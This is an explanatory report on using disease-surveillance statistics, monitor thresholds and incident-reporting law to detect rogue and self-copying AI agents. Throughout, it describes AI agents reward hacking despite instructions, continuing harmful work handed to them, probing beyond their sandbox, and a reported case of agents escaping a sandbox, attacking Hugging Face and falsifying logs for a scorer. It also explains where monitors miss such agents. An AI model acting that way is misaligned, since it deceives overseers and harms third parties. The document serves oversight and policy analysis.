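Series in which the count is usually zero need another adjustment. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* tried C2 on New York City's records and raised the minimum standard deviation it could use from 0.2 to 1. In these series, the change raises the number of cases needed to set off an alarm from one to three. Counts of rogue agent sightings would probably also be zero most of the time.

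The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small excesses. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, give it in this form:

today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + today's count − k)

Here k is a number somewhat above the expected count, so the total stays near zero in normal times. In the same city, let k be 42 and the alarm level 10. If complaints rise to 44 a day and stay there, the total grows by 2 a day and reaches 10 on the fifth day. C1 would never raise an alarm, because 44 is below its limit, and within a week its expected count would rise to 44. Despite their names, C1 and C2 do not keep a running total. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) found that a true CUSUM, applied to the errors of a forecasting model, performed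 significantly better than the EARS methods.

The third method, the Farrington regression, uses several years of data. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, describe the current version, which usually fits the last five years of weekly counts to an equation with a trend and a seasonal term:

log(expected count) = constant + slope × week number + seasonal term

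It gives less weight to weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks do not inflate the forecast. It then calculates an upper limit for the current week and a score:

score = (actual count − expected count) ÷ (upper limit − expected count)

A score of 1 or more triggers an alarm. If the equation predicts 20 cases with an upper limit of 32, a count of 35 scores (35 − 20) ÷ (32 − 20), or 1.25.

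Nobody has five years of comparable data on AI agents, and their use is growing so fast that last year's counts would be a poor guide to this year's. Monitors would probably have to start with short baselines and accept the extra false alarms.

### Speed against false alarms

Watkins and colleagues measured the trade-off between early detection and false alarms using 14 years of reports of Ross River virus, a mosquito-borne disease, in Western Australia. Two epidemiologists marked 15 outbreaks in the records, and the researchers then set each algorithm's threshold to produce a chosen rate of false alarms. At about one false alarm every six months, the best algorithm caught 60% of the outbreaks within their first week. At about one every three years, the best caught 27%.

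Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 algorithms on simulated weekly counts. Five of them show the range:

| Method | Weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 71.9% |
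| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% |
| OutbreakP | 59.9% | 70.4% | 67.9% |

CUSUM's 80.5% is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm that went off at random in 44% of weeks would catch about 82% of outbreaks lasting three weeks. The researchers used default settings, and CUSUM would have raised fewer alarms with a higher threshold. OutbreakP did worse than Bayes 3 in all three columns, so it is useful to compare methods before arguing about thresholds.

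England's public health agency faces the same choice every day with more than 12,000 series of counts. In Noufaily and colleagues' simulations, the agency's daily method typically detected outbreaks two or three days sooner than the Farrington regression. It raised no alarm on 95.3% of days without an outbreak, against 98.1% for Farrington. Across 12,000 series, those rates would mean roughly 560 and 230 false alarms a day. Seasonal flu probably caused some of the extra alarms, because the simulations included it but did not count it as an outbreak.

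A common difficulty is that a count can be statistically unusual without mattering to anyone's health. Burkom (2008) found that expert knowledge had not been enough to solve this problem in automated systems. In data on AI agents, a popular new product could cause a bigger jump than any rogue agent.

### Many streams and rare cases

If daily counts follow a bell curve with a known mean and spread, an alert threshold three standard deviations above the mean gives a false alarm about once in 741 days. A company watching 500 such streams, perhaps one for each data center and type of complaint, would get about 0.7 false alarms a day. To reduce that to one a month, it would have to raise the threshold to about 3.8 standard deviations, which would make small problems harder to detect.

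Real systems give more false alarms because they have to estimate the mean and spread. With only seven days of data, even normally distributed counts produce a false alarm about once in 65 days, or nearly 8 a day across 500 streams. In Noufaily and colleagues' tests, C1 gave a false alarm on about 8% of days, which would be 39 a day across the same 500 streams. They ran it on overlapping seven-day totals, which probably explains part of the higher rate.

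Data streams with few events can still produce many false alarms in total. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* examined 959 real data series and found the lowest rate of false alarms among the rarest diseases. But there were so many rare diseases that they produced more false alarms in total than any other group.

In the earlier example of the cloud company, about 8% of alarms were real. That share can be far lower when a test checks individual sessions. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, 10 of them run by rogue agents, and its test has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The test flags 9 of the rogue sessions and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If the provider checks the flagged sessions with a second test that has the same sensitivity and specificity but makes unrelated errors,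 about 8 rogue sessions and 1 innocent one remain flagged, so about 89% of the remaining alarms are real.

The improvement is much smaller if some innocent sessions fool both tests for the same reason.

| First test's false alarms that share a cause fooling both tests | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 89% |
| 1% | 11 | 42% |
| 10% | 101 | 7% |
| 50% | 501 | 2% |

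Two language models reading the same transcript would probably make many of the same mistakes, particularly if one company trained both. A check based on a transcript and one based on a payment record are more likely to go wrong for different reasons.

### BioWatch and Google Flu Trends

BioWatch, a US program that tests city air for biological weapons, had this problem. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in 2003, and by 2015 it had about 600 air collectors in more than 30 cities and a budget of nearly $87 million a year. Laboratory staff test the filter from each collector for a genetic signature of each germ on a short list, and if they find one, they look for further signatures of the same germ.

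Both steps came back positive 149 times from 2003 through 2014, according to *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. None of these alerts involved an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a sometimes fatal disease. The relative was similar enough to test positive at both steps, and before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to check how common it was.

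The tests rarely produced alerts, but every alert was false because there were no attacks to detect. If 600 collectors had each supplied one sample a day for twelve years, the false alert rate would have been about one in 18,000 samples. The early network was smaller, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

DHS officials objected to the term "false positive" because the system had detected something real in the air. The distinction made little difference to the people who had to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) describes local health officials disregarding alerts, sometimes after hours of tense deliberation. In December 2012 the program adopted tests that could tell the harmless relative from the dangerous germ, and there were no further alerts through 2014. GAO was cautious about crediting the new tests,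 because the number of alerts had also varied a lot in earlier years for unknown reasons.

BioWatch is still running. Mauroni (2026) writes in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* that no one wanted to close a program that might one day catch a real attack, because of the blame that would follow. A monitor for rogue agents could be kept running for years for the same reason, even if it didn't work.

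Google built Google Flu Trends to predict CDC's flu figures from what people typed into its search engine. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports that by February 2013, the system's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double CDC's. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The original version also missed the 2009 pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, partly because some of its search terms tracked winter rather than flu.

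The relationship between searches and illness was unreliable, so a better threshold would not have solved the problem. People noticed the problem only because the CDC kept collecting reports from doctors and laboratories. People monitoring AI agents have no independent count to check their results against, and agents' behavior may change with every new model.

### Alert overload in security teams

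Computer security teams receive far more alerts than they can read. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyzes about 115.6 million network alerts from four years at a supercomputing center in Illinois. The center's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, which is more than 2,600 per person even on the quietest days, though from 2020 software handled some of them automatically.

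Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks, and at least 27% were linked to failed attempts. Another 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the alarm detected what it was meant to detect but the activity had a legitimate explanation. They cite *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), in which security staff said in interviews that benign triggers caused most of their false alarms. An alert about an AI agent that a researcher has told to attack a test server would also be a benign trigger.

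The 0.01% still amounts to more than 11,000 alerts, from at most 11 successful attacks. In a November 2021 break-in, a single captured server set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of the same type. Grouping alerts by machine or account before anyone reads them would therefore remove much of the review work without raising any threshold. The network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 attacks at any threshold, so finding those required other kinds of data.

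Too many alerts can make a working alarm useless, because staff may miss the ones that matter. In 2013, security tools at the US retailer Target raised alerts about an intrusion, but the security team did not act on them in time, and the thieves took about 40 million payment card numbers.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

A sensible threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of responding to a false alarm, M the loss that a response to a real case would prevent, and p the probability that the alarm is real. Responding is worthwhile if the expected saving, p × M, exceeds the expected waste, (1 − p) × F. That is the same as:

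p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a missed rogue agent costs $100,000 and any of three responses would prevent the loss. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the alert threshold depends on which response is used.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Worthwhile if the chance of a real case is above |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | $50 | 0.05% |
| Warn partner companies | $1,000 | 1% |
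| Suspend the account | $5,000 | 4.8% |

In the million-session example, an alarm from the first test has a 0.9% chance of being real, which justifies a second look but not a warning or a suspension. If a second, independent test also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 89%, which justifies all three. If half of the first test's false alarms shared a cause that also set off the second test, the chance after both alarms would be only 2%, enough for a warning but not for a suspension.

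Responding in stages eases the tradeoff between speed and false alarms because the first stage can have a low threshold without disturbing many people. At England's health agency, for example, algorithms produce statistical alarms, staff assess the risk behind each one, and the agency acts on only some of them. BioWatch also leaves the decision about a positive result to a local committee. Health authorities reserve their most disruptive alarms, such as a WHO emergency declaration, for evidence that has passed several earlier checks.

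The cost formula has two practical limits, staff time and uncertainty about losses. If the $50 pays for half an hour of an analyst's work, checking 1,000 alarms a day would take more than 60 people, so software would have to do most of the checking. The loss from a self-sustaining agent is also very uncertain and could be huge. Under the formula, a $10 million loss would justify suspending all of the roughly 1,000 accounts flagged each day without a second test, though nearly all of them would be innocent. In practice, false alarms would become more costly as they accumulated, because customers would leave and staff would stop believing the alarms. A company that fears a very large loss would do better to spend more on the second test than to suspend a thousand customers a day.

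Each stage also takes time. BioWatch needs 12 to 36 hours from the moment a collector catches a germ to a verified result, and a similar delay may be too long for a fast-moving AI agent. A company could shorten the wait by starting with a step that is easy to reverse, such as cutting an agent's internet access for half an hour while someone checks. This disrupts an innocent customer much less than closing the account, so the company can set a lower threshold for it.

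### Setting thresholds without confirmed cases

Nobody can measure a test's sensitivity to self-sustaining agents, because there are no confirmed cases to try it on. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure. A company can run the test on ordinary traffic for a few weeks, assume that nearly all the alarms are false, and choose the threshold that gives as many alarms as its staff can properly check. Watkins and colleagues set their thresholds similarly, by fixing the false-alarm rate first. But a monitor set this way might still miss every rogue agent.

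Planted cases can fill part of the gap. In *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, researchers inserted artificial outbreaks into real medical records and ran a detection algorithm in 52 surveillance cycles over a year. At each threshold they measured the average delay before detection, the number of false alarms a day and the number of patient records they involved. A manager could then see how many extra records staff would have to check to find an outbreak a day sooner.

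Cloud companies and inference providers could do the same with a harmless test agent. It might pay for its own server from a prepaid account, work around the clock and copy itself to another machine that the testers own. A few coordinators would know about the drill and could stop the agent at any time, but they would not tell the staff who handle alerts. The testers would record when the agent first set off an alarm, when a person noticed it and what that person did. The person's response matters because OpenAI's responders largely understood the June 27 alert and still let the run continue.

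A company should decide before the drill what counts as a pass, for instance finding nine out of ten test agents within three days. DHS skipped this step with BioWatch. DHS said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that DHS had never specified the technical performance needed to detect such an attack and could not draw conclusions from its tests.

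It also takes many drills to show that a monitor has high sensitivity. If a monitor finds all 30 test agents, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to agents like the ones in the drill. DHS could not release dangerous germs in a city, so it relied on harmless substitutes and laboratory chambers, and GAO warned that this limited what the results could show. Test agents have the same limitation because their designers can include only the behavior they think of. Records of real incidents are a useful supplement unless the developers have already used them to tune the monitor, as OpenAI did with the July attack.

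## Estimating growth from incomplete reports

An alarm shows only that a count is unusually high. It is harder to tell whether agents are going rogue more often, because reports can double even if the rate hasn't changed. Operators may be running twice as many agents. A famous attack may prompt people to report things they would previously have ignored. Companies may also start reporting within days instead of months, so new reports arrive alongside late ones from earlier incidents.

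*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that an AI system failed, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definitions. The losses compound, so if 70% of incidents pass each filter, about 12% reach the database. If 80% pass each one, about 26% reach it, and the count more than doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same.

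Databases that depend on press coverage also overrepresent large English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes. Public interest in AI raises their counts, while familiarity lowers them because the press stops covering routine failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting probably has the much larger effect.

### Correcting a count in three steps

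Suppose that by early December a monitor has received 12 reports of rogue agents active in November. The figures are invented, but the method is the standard one:

1. **Allow for late reports.** In earlier months, 40% of the eventual reports had arrived by this stage. The 12 reports therefore imply 12 ÷ 0.40 = 30 events.
2. **Divide by exposure.** In May there were 15 events and a million agents in use. By November there were two million agents. The count has doubled, but the rate is 15 events per million agents in both months.
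3. **Adjust for publicity.** If news coverage made people 1.5 times as likely to report an event in November as in May, the comparable figure is 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 events. The rate has fallen to 10 per million.

Each step adds uncertainty. Chance variation alone makes 12 reports compatible with about 16 to 52 events. The 40% figure also has to be current. If companies began reporting faster and 80% of reports arrived by early December, the same 30 events would produce 24 reports, and an analyst still using the old figure would estimate 60 events. None of these estimates include events that nobody ever reports.

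Publicity is the hardest to adjust for because real attacks also cause news coverage. If coverage and attacks rise together, dividing by a publicity factor can remove some of the real increase.

### Six phases of an AI incident

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied these corrections to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. They wanted to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, as health agencies did when COVID-19 data were poor, and to match the response to the phase. They did not expect to calculate an exact risk from such data.

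| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with less harm |
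| Rare and mitigated | Controls are working and incidents are infrequent |

They used two main statistical tools, a hidden Markov model and a change-point method. The hidden Markov model represents each month as being in one of several unseen states, each with its own typical number of incidents, and estimates the state from the counts. The change-point method estimates the dates when the average level shifted, with a penalty for each extra date so that it doesn't count every small fluctuation as a shift.

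### The test on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such methods, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared this record with 75 incidents from the database, dated July 2014 to February 2025. The average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. Their fitted delay curve implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average.

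The database and California's record barely matched. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for a time lag raised it only to 0.20. The phases derived from the database agreed with those from California's record in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. In October 2023 the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California's record dropped to almost none, from a previous rate of six to eight a month, while the database showed a rise in risk because of the press coverage.

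Even complete press coverage would not have produced matching counts, because the database includes incidents outside California and disputes such as an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its software.

The statistical models also had very little data, and counts of self-sustaining agents would be even sparser. The database had no incidents in 57% of months and never more than four in one month. The hidden Markov model assigned each monthly count its own state, which merely restated the data. The change-point method found three shifts in the database and five in California's record, and only two of them coincided. A small change to one threshold moved 26 months between "endemic and mitigated" and "endemic and unmitigated".

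Mileage data helped a little in interpreting the incident count. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat while the rate per mile fell, which suggests to Abraham and colleagues that the count stayed up because of more driving, rather than more dangerous driving. The data fit that explanation, but the fall in the rate was small enough that it could be due to chance.

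They concluded that models alone were inadequate, because the models don't include information about who is deploying a system, where, and under what rules. They proposed that panels of experts decide the phase, using the models' output as one input. They tried out this reasoning themselves, without convening a panel. They set aside Tesla's cars, which human drivers supervised, and read the other reports for changes in deployment, such as Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This identified two of the most important shifts in California's record.

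The result is promising, but it was not a blind test because they had already analyzed California's record. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which let them use incidents as a proxy for mileage. A panel on rogue agents could not assume this, because a new model may behave quite differently from the last.

### The deepfake case

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, have no mandatory incident record and no equivalent of mileage to measure exposure. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They estimated exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, and publicity from Google searches for "deepfake". Half of the reports since 2021 appeared within about a day, but correcting for late reports still multiplied the newest month's count by up to five, so the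 count is least certain for the month officials care about most.

A typical increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. After all three corrections, the change-point method dated a lasting rise to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The rise appeared under many settings, but its date is less certain, because a more sensitive setting puts the main jump in January 2023. The label for the later months is also debatable, because they are "endemic and mitigated" under the six-phase rules but "endemic and unmitigated" under the simpler rules that the paper prefers for this case.

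Nobody could suspend self-sustaining agents, just as nobody can suspend deepfake software that thousands of people have already copied. Self-driving car tests are easier to stop, and Uber suspended its own within days of a fatal crash in 2018.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a September paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, apply it to agents that pick up unsafe behavior from one another. In its simplest form:

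R = d × q

Here d is the number of contacts an agent makes while rogue, and q is the chance that each contact passes the behavior on. Contacts include messages and shared files. The value of d depends on how often the agent makes contact and how long it stays rogue before it corrects itself or someone stops it.

Suppose each rogue agent makes four contacts and an outbreak has reached 100 agents.

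| Chance per contact (q) | R | New cases in the next three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 80, 64, 51 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 120, 144, 173 |

The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. When R is above 1, it grows until it runs out of susceptible agents or someone intervenes. Stopping rogue agents in half the time would halve d and bring an R of 1.2 down to 0.6. Small outbreaks can die out by chance even when R is above 1. With R at 1.2, an outbreak that starts from one agent with four contacts would do so about 60% of the time, so a few outbreaks that died out would not show that R was safely below 1.

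Wu and colleagues separate spread from seeding, in which an agent goes rogue without learning the behavior from another agent. At R = 0.8, each seed leads to five cases on average, including itself, so 10 seeds would produce 50 cases and 20 would produce 100. If operators ran twice as many agents, cases would double even though the behavior was no more contagious. To estimate R, investigators need to know which agent exposed which, as well as the number of cases.

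The paper's own experiments do not measure R. Wu and colleagues found that some test environments that looked separate could exchange data. They also handed agents unsafe work already in progress and told them to continue it. Across four model services, agents took the harmful action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of tasks after the handoff. When asked directly for the same harm, they took the action in 10% to 90% of tasks, so an agent that refuses a harmful request may still continue harmful work that is handed to it.

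The experiment covered only 20 scenarios, ran each one once, and did not test whether the second agent would influence a third. Using 40% as q in the formula would be a mistake, because real agents may ignore most of what they read from strangers.

### Spread of behavior and spread of copies

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spread through larger groups of agents. He gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to cheat. His 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model. About 7% of that model's agents cheated when working alone. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so q can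 vary from almost zero to almost one between models.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

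Some agents began cheating without copying another cheater. Excluding the planted agents, 11% is about 21 agents per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so most of the early cheaters could not have copied it. Vaid found in a separate experiment that seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat.

In these experiments, cheating spread among agents that were already running, and no agent copied itself. Much of the cheating disappeared once the conversation was gone. Of the fresh agents that took over with only a predecessor's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

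Ideas can last longer if agents save them to files. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed ideas along chains of agents whose conversations were erased between meetings. Some ideas kept spreading after their original content had faded, which would complicate any case definition based on wording. For rapid growth, the researchers found that each agent must meet more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing the idea on. This threshold is equivalent to R = 1. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

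A warning would not stop the laboratory worm, which spread by copying itself. Each copy adds a running agent and needs a machine to run on, so monitors should count new copies separately from converted agents. OpenAI had started all of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, so they are not evidence of self-copying. Some of their shared habits may have come from training rather than from one another, since most ran the same research model. Similarly, most of the children who fell ill in 1993 shared a source of infection, the same chain's hamburgers.

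### Denominators and cohort studies

A rate needs a denominator, and no single one fits every kind of rogue agent.

| What is counted | Possible denominator | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents in a developer's tests | Test runs or tasks completed | The developer |
| Rogue agents using a hosted model | Agent sessions or hours of activity | The inference provider |
| Self-sustaining agents on rented computers | Accounts checked | The cloud company |
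| Self-sustaining agents on captured or private machines | Machines examined | Nobody has a complete list |

Anthropic could calculate a break-in rate from its review of test runs because the review covered a defined set of records. A global count of rogue agents would have no comparable total to divide by. Dividing the count by AI spending or by the number of agents sold would at least show whether reports were growing faster than use, but neither figure would account for self-sustaining agents that copied themselves. For those agents, a more informative measure would be the share of a company's checked accounts that turn out to be rogue, provided that the company chose the accounts at random.

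A cohort study has a known denominator because researchers enroll a defined group, follow everyone in it and record who later has a problem. Researchers used this method to link smoking with heart disease. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) used it to follow 200 agents, built on nine models, as each completed the same 18 tasks. They measured an agent's age in completed tasks rather than hours because some models work faster than others.

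The outcome was probing, which meant that an agent went beyond its assigned folder, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked. Agents probed in 18% of tasks, but 36% of agents probed at least once, so anyone publishing a rate should state whether it is per task or per agent. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high after an agent had opened an unnecessary file earlier in the same task, with an uncertainty range of 1.08 to 3.55. Agents opened fewer unnecessary files as they gained experience, but probed about as often as before.

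These rates come from an artificial workplace, and Jiang and Colditz caution that deployed agents may behave differently. A third factor might cause both the file-opening and the probing, in which case preventing one would not reduce the other. Most probing is also far milder than a break-in.

A cohort of this size is far too small to study break-ins directly. At Anthropic's rate of about one in 47,000 runs, observing ten break-ins would take about 470,000 runs. Developers and inference providers already have logs on that scale and could use them to follow a random sample of deployed agents. They could test whether common behavior such as probing predicts the rare serious cases, and whether the risk changes as agents accumulate memory. An agent that left its operator's systems would disappear from the logs, so the researchers should record and investigate every unexplained disappearance as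 a possible case.

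## Legal duties to report and their deadlines

The people best placed to report an incident often have reasons to keep quiet, and unreported incidents go uncounted. Lawmakers can make reporting compulsory, and must then decide who has to report, who receives the report, what event starts the reporting period and how long it lasts. They must also decide how to protect people who report and punish those who don't.

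### Notifiable diseases

English law requires both doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases. A doctor who suspects that a patient has a listed disease, such as measles or cholera, must notify the local authority in writing within three days, or by phone within 24 hours if the case is urgent. The laboratory that identifies the germ must separately notify the national health agency within seven days. Doctors' reports come earlier because they require only reasonable suspicion, but they are less reliable than laboratory reports, which also cover patients whose doctors forgot to report them.

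In the US, each state has its own list of diseases that doctors must report. Deadlines range from immediately, by phone, for diseases such as anthrax to about a week for less urgent ones. Federal privacy law lets doctors give patients' details to a health department without the patients' consent. States can punish doctors for not reporting but rarely do so.

Many cases still go unreported. Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose reviewed US studies in 2002 and found that between 9% and 99% of cases were reported, depending mostly on the disease. The average was 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases as a group, and 49% for all other diseases. Some doctors don't know that a disease must be reported, and others assume the laboratory will report it.

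Automation can help with reporting. In Hawaii, Effler and colleagues (1999) had three laboratories send results to the health department electronically, alongside the existing system. The number of reports rose 2.3-fold, and the electronic ones arrived 3.8 days earlier on average. An inference provider's monitoring software could also draft reports automatically, but someone would have to screen out false alarms before the reports were sent.

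### Cyber incident rules

Cyber rules have shorter deadlines than most disease rules, and the two EU laws below require several reports on the same incident.

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | CISA, the federal cyber defense agency | Final rule not yet issued as of November 10, 2026 |
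| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organizations in listed sectors, including cloud companies | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | National response team or authority | Applies through national laws, some of them late |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Awareness of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and the EU's cyber agency | Reporting began on September 11, 2026 |
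| US securities rule | Publicly traded companies | The company's decision that an incident is material to investors | Four business days | The public, through a securities filing | Took effect in December 2023 |

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA. The deadline for the final rule slipped from October 2025 to May 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. CISA then aimed for September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026) and sent the rule to the White House on October 1 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), so the law's reporting deadlines did not yet bind anyone more than four years after it passed.

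The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter as much as the deadline's length. Under the securities rule, the four days begin only once a company decides that an incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but a slow internal review can still postpone the report by weeks. Under NIS2, the deadline runs from when the organization becomes aware of the incident. An incident counts as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, so a company cannot wait to see whether harm occurs.

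### How the AI rules define an incident

The three US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, use the same term, "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that they define it identically. The text of the California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

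- **Weights.** Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

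A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

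Under this definition, a model could copy its weights to a stranger's server and run there for months without anyone being required to report it. If nobody was hurt, only the deception category could apply, and a model that copied itself openly might not meet that one either.

The laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The small models that may soon spread between household devices fall far below that threshold. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to.

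EU law has two separate duties. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Its definition of a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
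- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for those models sets fixed deadlines. Developers who sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, which includes a model copying its own weights out without authorization. The five-day deadline applies even if nobody is injured.

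| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts January 1, 2027 |
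| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Learning of the incident | 72 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Awareness of the incident; report as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Depends on high-risk rules that EU lawmakers have backed postponing to December 2027 |
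| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Published July 2025; EU fines possible from August 2026 |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the police or another suitable authority. The trigger in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded most usefully for surveillance, because a developer cannot delay its report simply by declining to reach a formal conclusion.

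### Would the July attack have required a report?

Arnold and Llerena examined this in July, soon after OpenAI took responsibility. Three of the four categories in the state laws require greater harm than the attack on Hugging Face caused. The fourth, deception, has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met all of them.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found falsified logs, which slightly strengthen the case that the agents deceived the company. But the agents wrote those logs for the automated scorer, so a lawyer would still have to argue that the scorer was one of OpenAI's "controls".

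SB 53's evaluation exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was built to elicit hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it describes the law as expressly excluding this kind of test.

The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe, but this attack caused limited damage, far short of $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena also object more generally, and persuasively, that deciding whether an incident involved deception or showed a greater risk often takes an investigation, while a report is meant to give the authorities enough information to start one.

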